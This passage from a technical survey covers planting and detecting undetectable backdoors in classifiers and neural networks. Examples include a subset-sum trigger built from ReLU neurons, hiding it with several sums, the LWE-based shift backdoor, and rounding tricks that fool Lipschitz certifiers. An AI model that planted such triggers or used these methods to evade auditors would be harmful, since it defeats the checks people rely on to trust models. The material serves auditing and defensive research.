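An undetectable backdoor can still give its owner little that others lack. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues argued that their key is far smaller than the changes that fool classifiers without a backdoor. For many kinds of data, high-dimensional geometry implies that almost every input lies within roughly √D changes of one that the classifier gets wrong, and the key can be much smaller than that. But the geometric argument gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, so closer errors may exist.

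Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that, in the CLWE construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key's owner can. The Gaussian kernel suggests why. At a distance of 2√d, the similarity between two inputs is below 10^-34 of its maximum even for d = 1, so an honest network's decision at the shifted input is almost unrelated to its decision at the original. A random shift of the same length should then flip about half of all decisions, which is close to the 48.9 percent that Collins and colleagues measured for a fake key. Someone who tries ten random shifts would fail only about once in a thousand times. A search that follows the slope of the weighted sum would probably find a much shorter shift.

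A shorter key wouldn't solve the problem. The same quantity, exp(−2π²‖s‖²), determines both the similarity between x and x + s and the trace that the layers leave in the variance along s. If the key were short enough for an honest network to treat x and x + s as similar, an auditor could find the key by looking for a direction with unusual variance.

The owner can still flip nearly any decision with a single shift, without running the model first. But the remark weakens Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' broader conclusion about certifying robustness. They argue that if some training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, an undetectable backdoor for that method would yield a classifier that looks equally robust but has an adversarial example near every input. The argument is sound, but random Fourier features are a poor example of it, because honest networks of this kind are not robust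 at the distance the key requires. This objection does not apply to Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor, for random projections, because they prove that no efficient outsider can match its owner.

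## One-hidden-layer networks with trained weights

In most networks, unlike those with random features, training adjusts the hidden layer as well as the output weights. With d inputs and k hidden neurons, such a network computes

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(⟨w₁, x⟩ + b₁) + … + aₖ·ReLU(⟨wₖ, x⟩ + bₖ),

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Training may change every output weight aᵢ, weight vector wᵢ and bias bᵢ. A classifier compares f(x) with a threshold.

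Claims about how hard these networks are to understand often conflate three tasks that differ sharply in difficulty: learning the network from random labelled examples, recovering it by choosing inputs and observing outputs, and finding a trigger when the weights are known. A polynomial-time algorithm can use queries to reproduce any such network almost perfectly on average. But deciding whether some allowed input produces a given output is NP-complete, even when every weight is known.

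### Learning from random examples

Relearning a model defends against random triggers, so results about learning bear directly on auditing. For unrestricted inputs, these results are discouraging. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, assume that there are pseudorandom generators with long outputs in which each bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits. If so, no efficient algorithm can learn one-hidden-layer networks on n-bit inputs once the number of neurons grows with n, however slowly. For a fixed number of neurons k, a stronger assumption about one particular generator implies that learning takes at least n^(βk) steps, where β is a positive constant, so a polynomial-time learner may exist for each k, but its exponent must grow with k.

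Trained weights might be less contrived than the ones in these proofs, but making the weights random does not remove the difficulty. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) showed this for normal, uniform and other weight distributions. If a standard assumption about random logical formulas holds, no efficient algorithm provably learns most such networks under every input distribution.

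Restricting the inputs as well helps. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) cites a 2021 algorithm by Awasthi and coauthors that runs in polynomial time when the inputs are Gaussian and the weight vectors are not close to being linearly dependent. Adding a little random noise to any weights will almost certainly make them meet the second condition. But if the inputs are bits, adding this noise is not enough to make learning efficient, even when the bits are slightly blurred too. Daniely and colleagues prove this under the assumption that local pseudorandom generators exist.

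With Gaussian inputs and arbitrary weights, much depends on the signs of the output weights. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, settled the case in which all of them are positive and there are no biases. Earlier algorithms took more than polynomial time in either the number of neurons or the accuracy. The new one uses the identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. Subtracting the linear part leaves a sum of absolute values, and averages over labelled examples then give an estimate, up to a known factor, of the matrix

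Σ aᵢ·|⟨wᵢ, u⟩|^(2p)·wᵢwᵢᵀ

for a chosen direction u and power p. A high power favors whichever neuron lines up best with u. If one weight vector lines up 10 percent better than another, then at p = 25 it counts about 117 times as much, so the matrix's main direction nearly coincides with it. Many random choices of u give a rough estimate of every important neuron, and later rounds refine the estimates. Since the output weights are all positive, no two terms can cancel.

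Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, obtained essentially the same result that month, and also covered labels that no positive network fits exactly. An auditor could use this second result if the clean model is a positive network and an attacker has added a very rare spike. Zheng's algorithm always returns a positive network, whose squared error is at most about k³ times the spike's average squared size, up to logarithmic factors and a chosen tolerance. Positive networks are convex, so their output cannot rise briefly and fall back along any line. The returned network therefore leaves out the spike, and comparing it with the suspect model would expose a triggering input.

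Mixed signs allow cancellation. Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, give the example

ReLU(⟨v, x⟩) + ReLU(⟨u, x⟩) − ReLU(⟨v + u, x⟩),

which is 0 unless ⟨v, x⟩ and ⟨u, x⟩ have opposite signs. On Gaussian inputs, the chance of that is the angle between u and v divided by 180 degrees. Three neurons can therefore produce a behavior as rare as an attacker likes. Diakonikolas and Kane's algorithm for mixed signs takes time (dk/ε)^(O(k)), where ε is the allowed error and O(k) means at most a constant times k. Little improvement is possible for methods that only measure correlations between labels and functions of the input, a group that includes gradient descent on the squared error.

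Noise in the labels makes the problem provably harder. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, add a small Gaussian error to each label and allow biases. If CLWE is hard, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than always guessing the average label once the number of neurons grows faster than √(d log d). They leave open whether a noise-sensitive algorithm could succeed with exact labels, as lattice methods do for a single cosine neuron. An auditor who labels inputs with the suspect model has exact labels, except for rounding in the model's outputs.

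A second hidden layer closes this gap. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved under cryptographic assumptions that these networks are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs with exact labels. Qian did so for inputs drawn uniformly from a finite grid.

| Inputs | One-hidden-layer network | Learning from random examples |
|---|---|---|
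| Bits, any distribution | Number of neurons grows with n | Hard if local pseudorandom generators exist |
| Bits, any distribution | Fixed number of neurons k | At least n^(βk) steps, under a stronger assumption |
| Gaussian | Weight vectors far from linearly dependent | Polynomial time |
| Gaussian | Positive output weights, no biases | Polynomial time since October 2026 |
| Gaussian | Mixed signs, no biases | (dk/ε)^(O(k)) steps; polynomial time is still an open question |
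| Gaussian, slightly noisy labels | Mixed signs and biases | Hard if CLWE is hard |

In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the input distribution, so an algorithm that works for Gaussian inputs does not prove that the class is defendable. Loan applications, for example, have yes-or-no fields, so they resemble bit strings more than Gaussian vectors. The hardness results don't prove that the class is undefendable either, because a defender can also read the weights.

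### Recovering the network from queries

Choosing the inputs removes most of these obstacles. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that works for any signs and biases and achieves a small average error on Gaussian inputs. The network's output along a straight line through the input space is piecewise linear, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. The difference between the gradients on the two sides of a kink reveals the weight vector of the neuron that switched. Some kinks may lie too close together to separate, but Chen and colleagues prove that this happens only when the neurons involved are nearly alike, and that a much smaller group can then replace them. Linear regression combines the recovered neurons into a copy of the network.

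Average error says little about rare inputs, as one of their own examples illustrates. On a single input x, three neurons can form a bump:

ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − δ/2) + ReLU(x − a − δ).

The function rises to δ/2 in the middle of the interval from a to a + δ and is 0 outside that interval. Binary search fails because the slope is 0 at both ends of the line and almost always at the midpoint too, so an auditor can't tell which half to search. Finding the bump takes a number of queries proportional to 1/δ. The algorithm may also leave the bump out of its copy, since doing so raises the average squared error only in proportion to δ³. An attacker who wants a taller bump needs larger weights, and the algorithm's running time grows with the size of the weights.

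A copy without the bump would help a defender who compares the two models on each incoming input. But the copy isn't guaranteed to omit the bump, because it could reproduce the bump if a query happens to land there.

*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) goes further, with a method that recovers one-hidden-layer networks exactly, including any trigger, using a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of weights. The method requires weights in general position, which rules out, among other things, two straight pieces that follow the same formula. A bump violates this condition because the function is flat on both sides of it. Tiny random changes to the weights would restore general position, but an attacker has no reason to make them, and an auditor limited to queries cannot.

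### A trigger made from six numbers

With the weights in hand, an auditor doesn't have to search for the bump. The file lists its three neurons, which share a weight vector and have neighboring thresholds. It may still be hard to find an input that reaches the bump. Take six input bits and the weighted sum

S = 7x₁ + 11x₂ + 18x₃ + 23x₄ + 31x₅ + 42x₆,

and let three neurons compute ReLU(S − 70) − 2·ReLU(S − 71) + ReLU(S − 72). This is the bump with a = 70 and δ = 2.

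| S | Outputs of the three neurons | Combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or less | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 71 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 72 | 2, 1, 0 | 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 |
| 80 | 10, 9, 8 | 10 − 18 + 8 = 0 |

The output is 1 exactly when S is 71. If the three neurons are part of a larger network and have large enough output weights, they can change its decision when S is 71 and on no other input. To find the trigger, the auditor must find which of the numbers 7, 11, 18, 23, 31 and 42 add up to 71. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete in general. Here the only solution is 11 + 18 + 42, so the trigger is the input 011001.

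Dynamic programming finds the trigger without trying all 64 patterns of the six bits. It keeps a list of the sums reached so far and updates it for one weight at a time. After the weight 7 the list is 0 and 7, and after 11 it is 0, 7, 11 and 18. The weight 18 extends it to 0, 7, 11, 18, 25, 29 and 36, which is seven sums from eight subsets because 7 + 11 equals 18. After all six weights, the 64 subsets have produced 48 different sums. The target 71 first appears when 42 is added to 29, and 29 first appeared when 18 was added to 11. Tracing these steps backward gives the trigger, which turns on the bits with weights 11, 18 and 42.

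This method is far faster than trying every input when the weights have low precision. With 100 input bits and 8-bit weights from 0 to 255, S cannot exceed 25,500. The list never has more than 25,501 entries, so the whole search takes about 2.5 million steps instead of 2^100. If each weight has 100 bits, there may be almost as many different sums as subsets, and the method is hardly faster than trying them all. Much longer weights make the problem easier again. Lagarias and Odlyzko showed in 1985 that lattice reduction solves almost all subset-sum problems whose n numbers are random and have about n² bits each.

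Low precision also makes a single bump easier to hit by accident. With random 8-bit weights and a target near the middle of the range, about one random input in 1,850 hits the bump, so ordinary testing would find it.

Using several sums restores the difficulty without longer weights. Suppose a network computes twelve different sums of the same 100 bits, each with its own random 8-bit weights, its own target and its own three neurons. The attacker sets the targets so that one secret input hits all twelve. The network's output is the number of targets hit. It is 0 on more than 99 percent of random inputs and 12 on the trigger, and by a rough normal approximation fewer than one random input in 10^36 would also reach 12. Dynamic programming now has to track all twelve sums together, which means up to 25,501^12 combinations, or about 10^53, far more than the number of possible inputs. Multiplying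 each sum by a different power of 25,501 and adding the results gives an equivalent single sum with weights of about 170 bits, which hits its target only if all twelve sums hit theirs. Rounding weights to 8 bits therefore exposes a trigger that depends on one sum, but doesn't give the same protection in a wider network that combines several.

### Checking a network with one hidden layer

These examples are hard only because the inputs are bits. If the six inputs could be fractions, setting each to 71/132 would make S equal 71. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) explains why an auditor who may use fractions can find any behavior hidden in a network with only a few neurons. Once the auditor fixes which neurons are on, the network is linear, and linear programming quickly determines whether any input produces that on-off pattern and triggers the behavior. The auditor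 repeats this for each pattern, and three neurons have only eight.

The number of patterns can double with each added neuron, and Sälzer and Lange prove that the general problem is NP-complete even with a single hidden layer. The problem gives a network, a range for each input and a condition on the output, and asks whether any allowed input meets the condition. Their proof turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m conditions into a network with 2n + m hidden neurons:

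- For each variable x, two neurons compute ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), the distance between x and ½. For inputs from 0 to 1, this reaches ½ only at 0 and 1.
- For each condition, one neuron outputs 1 if a set of bits violates it and 0 otherwise. For "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", the neuron is ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 only if x₃ is 1 and the other two are 0.

The network adds the distances and subtracts the violations. Its output is n/2 if the inputs are bits that satisfy the whole formula, and less than n/2 otherwise. All the weights are 1, −1 or 0, so restricting the weights to low precision does not help the auditor.

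Katz and coauthors published a proof of NP-completeness for deeper networks in 2017, but it had gaps. The neurons meant to keep each input close to 0 or 1 also allowed values in between. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof.

NP-completeness is about the hardest networks, but an attacker needs a network that is hard to check and whose trigger they know. One-way functions provide such networks, because a 3-SAT formula can describe every step of computing one. If the attacker fixes the output to the function's value at a secret input s, anyone else who wants to satisfy the formula has to invert the function. A trigger is still easy to flag when it arrives, as it is with a visible signature check.

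A model with very few inputs is easier to check. The k neurons divide a d-dimensional input space into at most about k^d regions, and the network is linear on each of them. With 1,000 neurons and three inputs, there are at most 167 million regions, which a computer can check one by one. With 20 inputs, the limit is about 3 × 10^41. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that for any method of deciding whether the output is ever positive, the exponent in the running time must depend on the number of inputs, unless two complexity classes that most theorists consider different are equal. They also proved that, if the exponential time hypothesis is true, checking every region is essentially the best possible method.

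### Hidden directions in trained deep networks

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hide a backdoor for random ReLU features in one direction of the weights, and detecting it requires solving sparse PCA. Two papers from May 2026 try to extend this idea to trained image classifiers with many layers. The main obstacle is that nobody has exactly described the distribution of weights that honest training produces.

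*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* uses the original trained weights plus random noise as a stand-in for the honestly trained network. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient auditor can tell the backdoored network from this reference with an advantage that stays above a fixed constant as the layers grow. If the original network also makes its decisions by a large enough margin, the noise doesn't change them, so the reference is as harmless as the original. The theorem's comparison is idealized, however, because honest companies deliver trained weights without added noise. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* raises this objection and adds that the proof depends on ReLU neurons, while modern networks increasingly use other kinds.

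The experiments accompanying the theorem covered three architectures and three sets of small images. On CIFAR-10, one of these sets, the trigger worked on 93.5 to 99.6 percent of images. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. But the backdoored networks were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. The theorem's reference network makes the same decisions as the original, so an auditor with a labelled test set could distinguish it from the backdoored network by measuring accuracy. The guarantee applies only in the limit of very large layers, and it seems to have little bearing on networks as small as those tested.

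*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* argues that any network that distinguishes two classes must contain internal directions that separate them, and that an attacker can exploit such a direction instead of adding a foreign one. To detect the attack, an auditor would then have to decide which of two unknown distributions produced the weights. The paper conjectures that this is infeasible but does not prove it. In tests on a convolutional network and a vision transformer, the attack usually succeeded with almost no loss of accuracy. None of five standard defenses removed it without ruining the model, but an auditor who designed a test for this particular attack might do better.

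## Lipschitz, smooth and monotone models

The restrictions so far concern how a model is built, but a designer can also restrict how its output varies with its input, whatever its architecture. In a Lipschitz model, a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the output. Averaging a model's outputs over random noise in the input imposes a similar limit on a model that lacks one. In a monotone model, raising an input can move the output in only one direction. Each of these limits can defeat the $13.72 trigger from the bank example, but each still allows other triggers.

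### Margins in a Lipschitz model

Suppose a classifier computes a score f(x) and approves an application if the score is positive. Its Lipschitz constant is at most L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. The margin of the decision at x is m = |f(x)|. If someone changes x by a distance smaller than m/L, the score moves by less than L·(m/L) = m. It can't reach zero, so the decision stays the same. This covers every change of that size, including one that a dishonest trainer has prepared.

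Suppose the bank's classifier measures the loan amount in units of $100,000 and has L = 5. Adding $13.72 moves the input by about 0.00014 and the score by at most 0.0007. To get an application with a score of −0.2 approved, someone would have to move the input by at least 0.04, which is $4,000 if only the amount changes. The trigger could help only applicants whose scores were already within 0.0007 of approval.

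With several classes, the margin m is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, and the safe distance becomes m/(L√2). A large margin means little if L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers on the same small photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 reduced it to zero. The decision of a network with L = 1 was guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

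A designer can bound L layer by layer. Multiplying by a matrix stretches distances by at most the matrix's largest singular value, and a ReLU doesn't stretch them at all. The product of the layers' constants bounds L for the whole network, but often too loosely to be useful. If each of 32 layers can double a distance, the bound is 4.3 billion, even if no change to the input is doubled by every layer. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes. Designers therefore usually keep the bound at 1 for any depth by giving every layer a constant of 1, often with orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances.

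### Why a backdoor cannot imitate the certificate

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that a backdoored classifier can look exactly like a robust one, but this warning applies only if the training method allows an undetectable backdoor. A Lipschitz certificate rules out such a backdoor, at least for small triggers, because computing the certificate is an efficient test.

Suppose honest training produces networks with L = 1 that decide most inputs with a margin of at least 0.5, and a dishonest trainer wants to be able to flip any decision with a change of length 0.3. The auditor computes the largest singular value of every layer and the margin on a few ordinary inputs. If the layers satisfy the constraint and the margins are at least 0.5, no change of length 0.3 can flip those decisions. The backdoored network is therefore detectable, because it must fail a check that honest networks usually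 pass. The theorem holds for any weights that satisfy the constraint, including those chosen by a dishonest trainer. The warning still applies to networks whose robustness nobody can prove, such as those trained on the worst perturbations that known attacks can find.

The auditor must compute the bound correctly. A common method, power iteration, approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early overstates the safe distance. Brau and colleagues recommend a method that approaches it from above. They also describe errors that Tobler and coauthors found in the published code of one certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified a model's decisions on 98.42 percent of test images of handwritten digits, although changing the images within the certified distance often altered those decisions.

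A trainer can also exploit the difference between exact arithmetic and a computer's rounded arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, added one million to every neuron in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost exactly cancel, and neither affects the Lipschitz constant. But 32-bit numbers near one million are a sixteenth apart, so large rounding errors remain after the subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. A formally verified certifier, which assumes exact arithmetic, still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images as robust within a distance of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that distance that the network classified differently. The same change to a classifier of color photographs produced 370 false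 certificates.

The naturally trained versions of these models had no such failures at the standard distances. To prevent such failures, Murray bounds the rounding error over the whole region around an input and requires a margin large enough to cover it. The check takes milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate that the attack had shown to be false.

### Triggers beyond the certified distance

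A certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a tax model's maker keeps a list of favored people, those people's ordinary returns are the triggers. Nobody has to alter the returns, and the model can be wrong about them by a wide margin.

Yes-or-no fields weaken the restriction further. The distance between two strings of bits is the square root of the number of bits in which they differ, so different strings are at least 1 apart. However we label the 100-bit strings with +1 or −1, the labels differ by at most 2, so the rule satisfies L = 2 on these inputs. A standard theorem extends the rule to fractional inputs with the same constant. A limit of 2 therefore excludes no such rule, including one with a single secret exception. A limit of 0.2 does exclude some, because a decision with a margin of 1 then holds up to a distance of 5, so flipping it requires changing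 at least 25 bits.

Certified distances for images are short. The largest model in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has two billion parameters and classifies 57.0 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. It is both correct and certified up to a distance of 36/255 on 41.2 percent of them. If color values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, that distance allows 1,296 values to change by one step each. A 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 values, and changing them all by one step covers a distance of 1.52. That exceeds even the distance of 1 that another version was trained for, and that version is correct and certified on only 22.4 percent of images. A faint pattern over the whole picture could therefore be a trigger.

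Transformers are harder still to restrict. Standard attention multiplies together quantities computed from the text, so its sensitivity grows with the size of its inputs, without limit. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a modified transformer with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21 percent accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline raised the bound to 10^264, which would certify a decision with a margin of 1 only against input changes of up to about 10^-264. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for image networks without attention.

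### Averaging over noise

A bank can also impose a Lipschitz limit on a model that it didn't design. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest adding random noise to an input, running the model on the noisy copy, and averaging the results over many copies. For a model h with outputs between −1 and 1, the smoothed model is

h̃(x) = the average of h(x + t),

where each coordinate of t is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

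The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and so do those of a nearby input x′. If the distance between x and x′ is a tenth of σ, the clouds overlap by 96 percent. The two averages can then differ by at most 0.08, however malicious h is. In general, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ)·‖x − x′‖,

so the smoothed model has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 3.8/σ. About 1,060 noisy copies are enough to estimate h̃(x) to within 0.1 with 99 percent probability, and this number doesn't grow with the number of coordinates. At the bank, noise of about $137 in the loan amount would make an extra $13.72 almost irrelevant.

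In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed a similar method for classifiers, in which the classifier labels each noisy copy and each label counts as a vote. If the leading class gets a share p of the votes and the runner-up gets q, the decision stays the same within a distance of (σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q)), where Ψ⁻¹ converts a share into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. For σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90 to 10 percent, this distance is 0.64. Brau and colleagues derive the formula from a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ on the converted vote. In practice, the certificate is only probabilistic, because the shares are estimated from a finite number of votes.

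Noise also blurs differences that matter. If the true rule has Lipschitz constant K and ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a region of d-dimensional space, smoothing raises the average error by at most 2Kσ√d. The robustness guarantee doesn't depend on these assumptions, so a bank can measure the actual increase in error on its own test data.

The defense requires the noise level σ to be much larger than the trigger, so it needs a limit on the trigger's size. An attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger, and a bank that responds by raising σ eventually ruins the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues add that error-correcting codes can make a signature-based trigger work despite noise much smaller than the trigger. For their random-features backdoor, a key that changes 100 coordinates has a length of 20, and noise well above 20 in every coordinate would obscure most data.

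The bounds are weaker at practical input sizes than they look in theory. In the main example, K is at most d^(-3/4), and the smoothed model's error is at most three times the original error ε. The number of flipped bits needed to change the output much then grows like √d. But with ε = 0.05 and inputs of zeros and ones, the bound doesn't cover even one flipped bit until d reaches about nine billion. Sharper estimates of the overlap between clouds would lower that number, but the attacker could still choose the trigger's size after learning σ.

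### Distant inputs with nearly the same output

A Lipschitz constraint limits how far apart two outputs can be, but doesn't stop them from being too close together. For example, a linear score might have five whole-number inputs with weights 1.85, 0.47, 1.31, 0.62 and 0.39. Raising the first two inputs by 1 and lowering the other three by 1 leaves the score unchanged, because 1.85 + 0.47 = 1.31 + 0.62 + 0.39. With five weights, anyone can find this shift by trying the 32 combinations of signs. With thousands of weights, finding a shift that cancels this precisely is infeasible, but a trainer can choose the shift first and then draw weights that make it cancel.

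The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues does this for deep networks that meet three constraints:

| Constraint | Example | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The first layer multiplies n inputs by a fixed random matrix A, giving m outputs, with m much smaller than n | Random projections, which compress data while roughly preserving distances | Compression forces some distant inputs to have nearly the same output |
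| The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much | Leaky ReLU units, and matrices whose singular values are of similar size | Two nearly equal final outputs must already have been close after the first layer |
| The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range | Pixel values from 0 to 255 | With fractional inputs, linear algebra would quickly give anyone an exact match |

The trainer picks a secret shift z with n entries, each +1 or −1. For each row of A, the trainer draws an honest random row g and a tiny number b, and uses

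a = g + ((b − ⟨g, z⟩)/n)·z.

Since ⟨z, z⟩ = n, the new row satisfies ⟨a, z⟩ = b. If n is a million, ⟨g, z⟩ is typically around 1,000, so each weight changes by about 0.001, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1. But adding z to any input now changes each first-layer output by b, which is tiny, instead of by about 1,000.

Honest matrices have shifts like this too. Each shift moves all m outputs by at most κ√n with probability about (0.8κ)^m. There are 2^n possible shifts, so an honest matrix should have at least one such shift once κ is above roughly 2^(−n/m). The trainer's method is more likely to produce matrices with many such shifts, but the number of shifts varies little from matrix to matrix when m is much smaller than n. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between honest and tampered networks is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.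 This distance is the largest advantage any test can have in telling them apart, however long it runs.

With n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, √(m/n) is about 3 percent. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test with an advantage of about this size. Their guarantee is therefore weaker in this respect than the definition of white-box undetectability that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use, which requires the advantage to be negligible.

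The owner's advantage over everyone else is exponential. If LWE is hard, no efficient algorithm with all the weights can find any two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close as the owner's. The smallest gap that others can reach is larger than the owner's gap by a factor of at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm)·β),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. For the same n and m, this is about 10^296 divided by β. An honest trainer could even use the shift to prove who made the model, since nobody else could produce one.

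Bogdanov and colleagues tested the idea on images by training a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 grayscale pictures of clothing. The network's frozen first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and the later layers produced an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture. A linear classifier applied to the embedding was about 89 percent accurate, while purely linear models reach at most 84 percent. The shift changes each pixel by only one gray level, so to make the change visible they added a scaled-up version to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture looked very different from the original, but its embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was. Someone who knows such a shift could fool a system that uses embeddings to decide whether two pictures match.

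The experiment shows that the shift works, but it is too small for the theorem to guarantee any advantage. With n = 784 and m = 256, 2^(n/m) is only about 8, even before dividing by √(nm). The theorem also doesn't cover a classifier with ten outputs, because its last layers would compress the data again and others might find matches in those layers.

In a separate test of the first layer alone, with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted shift had a much larger advantage. It moved the output by 1.6 × 10^-10, while the best shift that three other algorithms found moved it by 0.03. An honestly generated matrix of this size would almost certainly have no shift as good as the planted one, so an auditor with unlimited time could recognize the tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient auditor could detect it.

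A sensitivity check reveals nothing here, because the network responds too little to the shift. The later layers aren't necessary. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a version with m = 1, where the first layer is a single linear score and the owner's shift changes it by roughly 2^-n. An auditor can easily calculate how much a small change can affect a linear score, but finding a large whole-number change with almost no effect can be infeasible. As with random features, a client can remove the trainer's advantage by supplying the random matrix.

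### Monotone models

A function of bits is monotone if turning a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. The idea extends to numerical inputs. For example, a designer can require that a loan score never fall when income rises and never rise when the requested amount rises. One way to guarantee this is to encode each input so that higher values are better, then allow only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions such as ReLU. An auditor can then confirm the property by checking that no weight is negative.

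If a model is monotone in the amount requested, so that a larger request never helps, a trigger that raises a request from $25,000 to $25,013.72 can't turn a refusal into an approval. Lowering the request to $24,986.28 still might, and so might changing a field with no natural order, such as an address, if the monotonicity rule doesn't cover that field.

Monotonicity also spreads any exception to other inputs. Suppose a model on 100 bits approves whenever more than 50 bits are 1, and an attacker wants it to refuse one particular input with 60 ones. To stay monotone, the model must also refuse every input made by changing some of those ones to zeros. Including the original, that is 2^60 inputs, which is less than one in a trillion of all 2^100, so random testing would almost certainly miss them.

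Monotonicity does not restrict a model's outputs on inputs with exactly half their bits set to 1. Suppose a rule on 100-bit inputs outputs 0 for fewer than 50 ones and 1 for more than 50, and an attacker chooses the output for each string with exactly 50. Two different strings with 50 ones each have a 1 where the other has a 0, so neither can be reached from the other by only turning bits on. Turning on a bit in such a string makes the output 1, and turning one off makes it 0. The rule is therefore monotone whichever outputs the attacker chooses.

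About 1.01 × 10^29 of the 100-bit strings, or 8 percent, have exactly 50 ones. The VC dimension of monotone functions on 100 bits is at least this number of strings. *Learning circuits with few negations* (2014) proves that some monotone functions of m bits take exponentially many queries to learn with an error rate below about 0.1/√m, which is 1 percent for 100 bits. This holds even if the learner chooses its queries and has unlimited time to analyze the answers. If one-way functions exist, using a pseudorandom function on the middle layer (the strings with as many ones as zeros) gives monotone models of polynomial size that no efficient algorithm can learn this accurately.

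An attacker can even move a whole rule into the middle layer by encoding each of 50 yes-or-no answers as a pair of bits, 10 for yes and 01 for no. Every valid input then has exactly 50 ones among its 100 bits, so a monotone model can compute any function of the original 50 answers. With a longer input, that function could include a signature check. A form with separate "yes" and "no" boxes uses this encoding even if nobody intended it, and requiring monotonicity in every box would then not restrict the model's behavior on properly completed forms.

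A bank could have a person review an application whenever changing one bit would change the decision, which takes 100 extra runs per application. This would flag every input in the middle layer. If the values there look random, it would also flag nearly all inputs with 49 or 51 ones, so the bank would have to review about 24 percent of random inputs. An exception outside the middle layer could still escape. In the example with 60 ones, the attacker can also make the model refuse every input formed by changing one of that input's 0s to a 1, along with everything below those inputs. No single change then turns the original refusal into an approval, and the enlarged exception still covers only about one random input in 27 billion.

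## Low-degree polynomials and constant-depth logic circuits

Unlike Lipschitz and monotone models, a yes-or-no model of low degree cannot make an exception for a tiny share of inputs. Degree is the largest number of input bits that can interact at once, and a rule that combines at most ten bits at a time cannot single out one pattern of 100 bits. Logic circuits with few layers have only approximately low degree, and the small difference is enough to allow a trigger.

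### Writing a function of bits as a polynomial

Encode each bit as +1 for yes and −1 for no. Every function f of n such bits, with real numbers as outputs, then equals exactly one sum of the form

f(x) = Σ f̂(S)·χ_S(x),

where S runs over all sets of bits and χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in S. This sum is the Fourier expansion of f, and the numbers f̂(S) are its coefficients. No bit needs a power above one, because the square of +1 or −1 is 1. As *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) explains, the expansion is unique because the 2^n products form a basis for the space of all such functions. The degree of f is the size of the largest set whose coefficient isn't zero.

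For example, suppose a rule returns x₂ if x₁ is yes and x₃ if x₁ is no. Its expansion is

f(x) = ½x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃.

The rule uses three bits but has degree 2, because no term multiplies all three.

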